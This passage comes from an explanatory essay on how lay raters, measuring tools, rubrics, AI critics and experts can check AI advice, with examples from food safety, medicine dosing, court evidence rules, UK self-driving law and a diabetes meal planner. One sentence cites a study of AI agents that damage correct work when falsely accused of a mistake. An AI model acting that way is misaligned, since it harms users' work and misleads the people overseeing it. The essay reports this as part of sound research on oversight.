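Underestimating the agent also lowered its score. An agent that made no random moves scored 7.92 when raters knew this, but 3.47 when they thought half its moves would be random. But accurate beliefs didn't always produce the best result. When 10% of moves were random, the agent scored higher with raters who wrongly assumed there were none (3.11) than with raters who knew the truth (1.47).

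Real people's expectations also seem to affect their labels. In a second study, one group watched a simulated self-driving car handle traffic well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving did.

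The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers also analyzed only 138 of the 259 people they recruited, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Expectations may therefore matter less, or more, in ordinary labeling.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the AI's current behavior before they start. If a company showed raters only the car's best drives, they might favor faster driving than the car could safely manage.

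## What helps lay people judge better, and when should an expert take over?

An aid helps only if it supplies what the judge is missing. A cook can't see bacteria however much she practices, so she needs a thermometer. A rater who can read a dinner plan may only need someone to tell her what it should contain.

### Instruments

A food thermometer replaces a bad cue, the color of the meat, with a good one, but the cook has to use it, put it in the right place and know what temperature to look for. In *An Observational Study of Thermometer Use by Consumers* (Duong, Shumaker and colleagues, 2020), 383 people in North Carolina cooked turkey burgers in test kitchens that contained a thermometer, thinking they were testing recipes. About half first watched a three-minute government video, and 75% of them used the thermometer, compared with 34% of the others. Those who had watched the video reached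 the center of the patty in 52% of their attempts, compared with 23% for those who hadn't. Among people who used a thermometer without having seen the video, 46% didn't cook the burgers to the recommended 165°F, according to Food Safety Magazine.

The timing of the advice seems to matter. In FSIS's *Grilling Experiment Executive Summary* (2022), 58% of people who grilled hamburgers from an ordinary recipe used a thermometer. When the recipe included safety steps, at least 95% did, though most thermometer users still put it in the wrong place. In FSIS's *In-Home Food Safety Behaviors and Consumer Education* (2021), a news segment shown in the waiting room had no significant effect, and neither did a label on a package of sausage in FSIS's *Breakfast Study Report Executive Summary*. The studies used different foods, so timing may not be the whole explanation. A chatbot that writes recipes can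 easily include the thermometer step and say where to put the thermometer.

A dosing syringe helps parents measure medicine accurately. In the trial by Yin and colleagues, parents measured the wrong dose 43.0% of the time with a cup and 16.2% of the time with a syringe, according to HealthDay's *Parents Often Make Dosing Errors With Liquid Medications* (2016). A later trial, *Pictograms, units and dosing tools, and parent medication errors* (Yin, Parker and Sanders, 2017), found that parents also did better with a tool that closely matched the size of the dose. A syringe can't reveal that a chatbot recommended too much medicine, but it makes the child more likely to get the recommended amount, so her father's report of how she did is better evidence about the advice.

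A thermometer or a syringe only helps if someone decides to use it. A driver who has stopped paying attention won't decide to use an aid, so she needs help built into the car, such as shared steering or an alarm.

### Checklists and reference answers

A lay judge can learn what a good answer should contain from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a rater applies one by one. A rubric is most useful for noticing what an answer leaves out, but she still needs the skill to apply the criteria. The crowdworkers who rated esophagus operations had a checklist and still barely agreed with the experts, probably because someone who has never operated can't easily recognize good "depth perception".

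Experts can help lay raters by writing criteria that need less judgment. For example, a dietitian should judge whether the amount of carbohydrate in a meal plan is appropriate. Once the dietitian has set a range for a particular patient, a lay rater with reliable figures can check whether each dinner contains 45 to 60 g of carbohydrate.

Yes-or-no questions also tend to produce more consistent answers, though they capture less detail. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labeled how a language model's answers changed. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.45 on a five-level scale and 0.68 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories.

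*ResearchQA* (2025) tested rubrics with AI judges rather than lay people. Rubrics brought the judges' choices between answers closer to the experts' in seven of eight fields. The AI judge still gave full marks too often, on 26.0% of rubric items compared with the experts' 12.3%. A developer who gives a rubric to lay raters should have an expert score some of the same answers to check whether the raters also give full marks too often.

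A reference answer can also supply a standard. If a dietitian writes one good dinner plan for a patient, the patient's daughter can compare the AI's plan with it and notice that a vegetable or a carbohydrate figure is missing. But she may also reject harmless differences. The reference plan that Karakas and colleagues used was unusually rich in fiber, and FluidTest's reference path may sometimes have been unusually cautious.

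For questions of fact, raters can compare an answer with published evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. On 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who also saw the AI's search results and quotes from web pages. The gain came mainly from sentences the AI had judged correctly, and the quotes did no detectable harm on those it had misjudged.

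### AI critics

An AI critic points out possible flaws to the rater. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries, which helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did the same for code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone, as Jain and colleagues note.

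Later studies help explain why. When Jain's team showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence, they correctly judged about 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a milder kind of help, showing people the AI's two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

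Help from newer AI models can still mislead raters when the model is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about false claims, biased answers, unsafe plans and similar matters. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Sonnet, each with a short reason. The majority answer of three raters was right on 61.7% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it, so the help seemed to make almost no difference overall. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it.

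Because of how the researchers assigned raters to these conditions, the study doesn't prove that the help caused the drop. Sonnet also had no search engine when it helped raters, but it had one for some of its own answers. Still, help from Google's Gemini was associated with a similar drop.

Experts can also have trouble evaluating an AI's judgments. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's judgments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They often left their own ratings unchanged even when they recognized a problem.

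A critic can also mislead people by what it leaves out. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which considers AI critiques of scientific papers, reports that a detailed critique can influence which issues human supervisors focus on. If an AI lists six small faults in a dinner plan for someone with diabetes, the rater may check all six and never think about insulin.

Having raters record their own verdict before they see the AI's can reduce overreliance, according to earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite. It also lets the developer measure how often the critic changed a right answer to a wrong one, which the developer couldn't tell from the final verdicts alone.

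### Practice

Practice can help lay raters. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of people working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Raters in both rounds came from the same pool, but not all of them took part in both, so some of the gain may be due to who stayed rather than to practice. The study also didn't test whether feedback on each answer would have helped more.

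The best kind of help changed as the raters improved. In the last round, web evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate overall. Developers therefore need to keep testing an aid after raters have learned the job.

Training should target the mistakes raters actually make. For example, a dietitian could correct raters' false belief about honey in a minute by showing them a few glucose readings.

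### Which cases should go to an expert

A developer who can't afford to have a dietitian check every plan has to choose which ones she sees. The simplest rule is to go by stakes. Let p be the chance that lay raters have missed a serious error, d the chance that the dietitian would catch it, and L the cost of the harm. Her check is worth its cost, c, if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose an expert's check costs $10, lay raters miss a serious error in 5% of plans, and the expert catches 80% of those. The check pays for itself if an error costs more than 10 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $250. A bland dinner costs much less than that, and a trip to the hospital after an insulin overdose costs much more.

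Developers can also assign judging tasks to experts or lay people by domain. Practitioners described in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported having to decide whether a labeling task needed expertise or could be done by crowdworkers. But "nutrition" is too broad for this decision, since a family can judge how a diabetic dinner tastes but not its long-term effects. Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow that avoids this problem by giving experts and lay users different criteria for judging the same answer.

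A third option is to send experts the cases on which other judges disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several AI models label tutoring transcripts, and experts focus on the cases where the labels differ. This uses experts' limited time well because disagreement often means that a case is hard or the instructions are unclear.

The AI's own confidence can also be used to decide which cases go to people. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on most of 1,918 sentences and sent people only the 280 it was least sure about. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also had web evidence. Shi and colleagues had less success on a wider range of tasks. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, even the best routing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the people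 or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### Errors that nobody disputes

Disagreement among raters can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose three lay raters check 1,000 dinner plans, of which 60 contain a serious error. The raters disagree about 40 of the bad plans and 60 sound ones. The other 20 bad plans rely on honey, and all three raters approve them. If a dietitian sees only the 100 disputed plans, she can find 40 errors but none of the 20 involving honey.

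The developer could also give her 100 plans picked at random from the 900 that everyone approved. If a share q of those plans contain the shared error, the chance that a random sample of m plans includes at least one is about

1 − (1 − q)^m.

Here q is 20/900, or about 2.2%, so 100 plans give her roughly a 90% chance of seeing the error. She would find only about two such plans on average, but one may be enough to show that the raters misunderstand honey. The developer can then search all 1,000 plans for honey and correct the instructions.

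Shi and colleagues' results suggest that shared errors can be common. On 28.2% of their questions, either Sonnet or the majority of unaided raters was right, but not both. On another 22.0%, both were wrong, though they may sometimes have given different wrong answers, which would have alerted an expert. Shared errors would probably be less common in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that AI models find hard.

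A random audit is a poor way to find very rare errors. If one plan in 10,000 contains a dangerous insulin dose, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it. The developer should send every plan that mentions insulin doses to a clinician instead.

An auditor can also deliberately include rare kinds of cases. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage correct work when falsely accused of a mistake, sets out a protocol in which two experts who haven't seen the automated results independently label 60 records. The records are chosen to cover every type of task, outcome and score. Such a sample is good for finding systematic mistakes, but to estimate how common they are, the researchers would have to weight each type of case by how often it occurs.

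### Common knowledge in court

American courts face a similar choice when jurors have to decide whether a doctor was careless. Under the usual rule, given in the Kansas case *Hubbard v Mellion*, the patient generally needs an expert to explain what proper care would have been, because diagnosis and treatment are typically outside an average person's knowledge. The "common knowledge" exception applies when the lack of care is obvious. A Utah Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg.

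Courts apply the exception narrowly. In *Murphy v. Schwartz* (Counsel Stack), a Tennessee court required negligence as blatant as a "fly floating in a bowl of buttermilk". The patient's lawyer argued that leaving a stroke victim unattended in an emergency room and leaving a dislocated shoulder untreated for four days were both plainly negligent, but the court still required expert evidence.

A stroke case from Kentucky is closer to the problem of judging an AI's advice. An appeals court thought jurors could decide without an expert whether a delay had harmed the patient, because everyone now knows that "time lost is brain lost". According to The Hospitalist, the state's Supreme Court disagreed because such general information wasn't enough to evaluate the particular claim. Similarly, a lay rater may know that people with diabetes should watch their carbohydrates but not know whether a particular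 dinner has too many for a particular man.

These rulings aren't evidence of how often jurors would be wrong. They also affect who can afford to sue. Henry's *Top court* reports that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, welcomed the Kentucky decision.

The federal rules of evidence separate lay from expert opinion in any kind of case. Under Rule 701, reprinted in Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an ordinary witness can give an opinion if it is based on what she perceived, helps the court and doesn't depend on specialized knowledge. The official notes, published by GovInfo (2023), describe lay testimony as the product of reasoning "familiar in everyday life". A witness who knows a drug from experience may say that a powder looked like it, but she would have to qualify as an expert to explain how it was manufactured. Because the rule classifies testimony, the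 same person can be a lay witness on one question and an expert on another.

Under Rule 702, as in force since December 2023 and printed by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, an expert's qualifications are not enough. The side that calls the expert must also show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reliably applies those methods to the case. AI developers could require the same of a dietitian who rejects a meal plan, because her degree doesn't show that she checked the carbohydrates.

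Imwinkelried (2025) points out in *The Continuing Battle over the Epistemology of Lay and Expert Testimony* that lawyers have an incentive to present expert evidence as lay evidence, because Rule 701, which covers lay testimony, is much easier to satisfy than the rule for expert testimony. The drafters amended Rule 701 in 2000 to exclude what the notes in Justia's *Rule 701* call the "expert in lay witness clothing". An AI company has a similar incentive to treat a medical question as a matter of user preference, because lay raters cost less than doctors.

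### Careful and competent drivers

British law judges self-driving vehicles by a standard taken from ordinary driving. According to *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets this standard above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

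Lay people helped shape the standard. In six public workshops, participants gave it moderate support but found its wording somewhat ambiguous. They readily described careful driving, such as anticipating hazards, but rarely mentioned crash rates. The draft principles also describe behavior. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because the first British services will be too small to produce enough crash data.

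Applying the standard takes more expertise. Officials at the agency that runs Britain's driving tests have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding comparison, with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Examiners can judge behavior on a test drive but, like passengers, they can't observe a crash rate. The Act therefore also requires the government to assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

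Most of this system isn't operating yet. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government opened applications for driverless pilot services in May (*Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, 2026). But London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's cars on Uber, operates under private-hire rules that require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). As of October, no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe (London Assembly Transport Committee, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

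### A meal planner for a household with diabetes

Suppose the daughter who wanted dinner plans for her father now uses an AI to plan the whole household's meals, and he has started taking insulin with dinner. Nobody in the family could check everything the planner does, but they can divide the checking.

| Check | Who or what should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will everyone eat it, and can the family afford it? | User | She knows their tastes and the local prices |
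| Are the portions the size the plan assumes? | Kitchen scale | People can't see grams |
| Does the carbohydrate total add up? | Calculator and food database | The printed total may be wrong |
| Is the chicken safe to eat? | Food thermometer | Color is unreliable |
| What happened to his blood sugar? | Glucose meter | He may not feel a high reading |
| How much carbohydrate should he have? | Dietitian | It depends on his health and drugs |
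| Does the diet leave out something important? | Dietitian | Nothing on the page marks an omission |

The thermometer matters more in this household than in most because Duong and colleagues list diabetes as a condition that raises the risk from foodborne illness. The clinician who prescribes the insulin should decide the doses, not the planner or the daughter.

On Tuesday the planner suggests honey chicken with rice and lists 45 g of carbohydrate per serving. Each serving contains 150 g of cooked rice (about 42 g of carbohydrate), some vegetables (3 g) and a tablespoon of honey (17 g). That adds up to about 62 g, so the planner left out the honey. The daughter can find the error with a food database, but if she believes that honey doesn't count, she may not enter it. A dietitian can prevent that mistake with one line on a checklist: "Count honey, syrup and fruit juice as sugar."

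The scale helps the daughter catch a different error. If she serves 250 g of rice instead of 150 g, her father gets another 28 g of carbohydrate, which brings the total to 90 g. Knowing the real total also makes a high reading after dinner easier to interpret.

The dietitian should approve the first plans and decide what would require another review, such as a new drug or several unexplained high readings. The patient should treat a low reading immediately, as his clinic has taught him, without waiting for a review.

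The dietitian should also look at a few plans picked at random, including ones that caused no trouble. Suppose the planner gradually removes nearly all the starch from his dinners. He likes steak, the totals add up and the meter shows no high readings, so nothing the family notices or measures would give her a reason to look.
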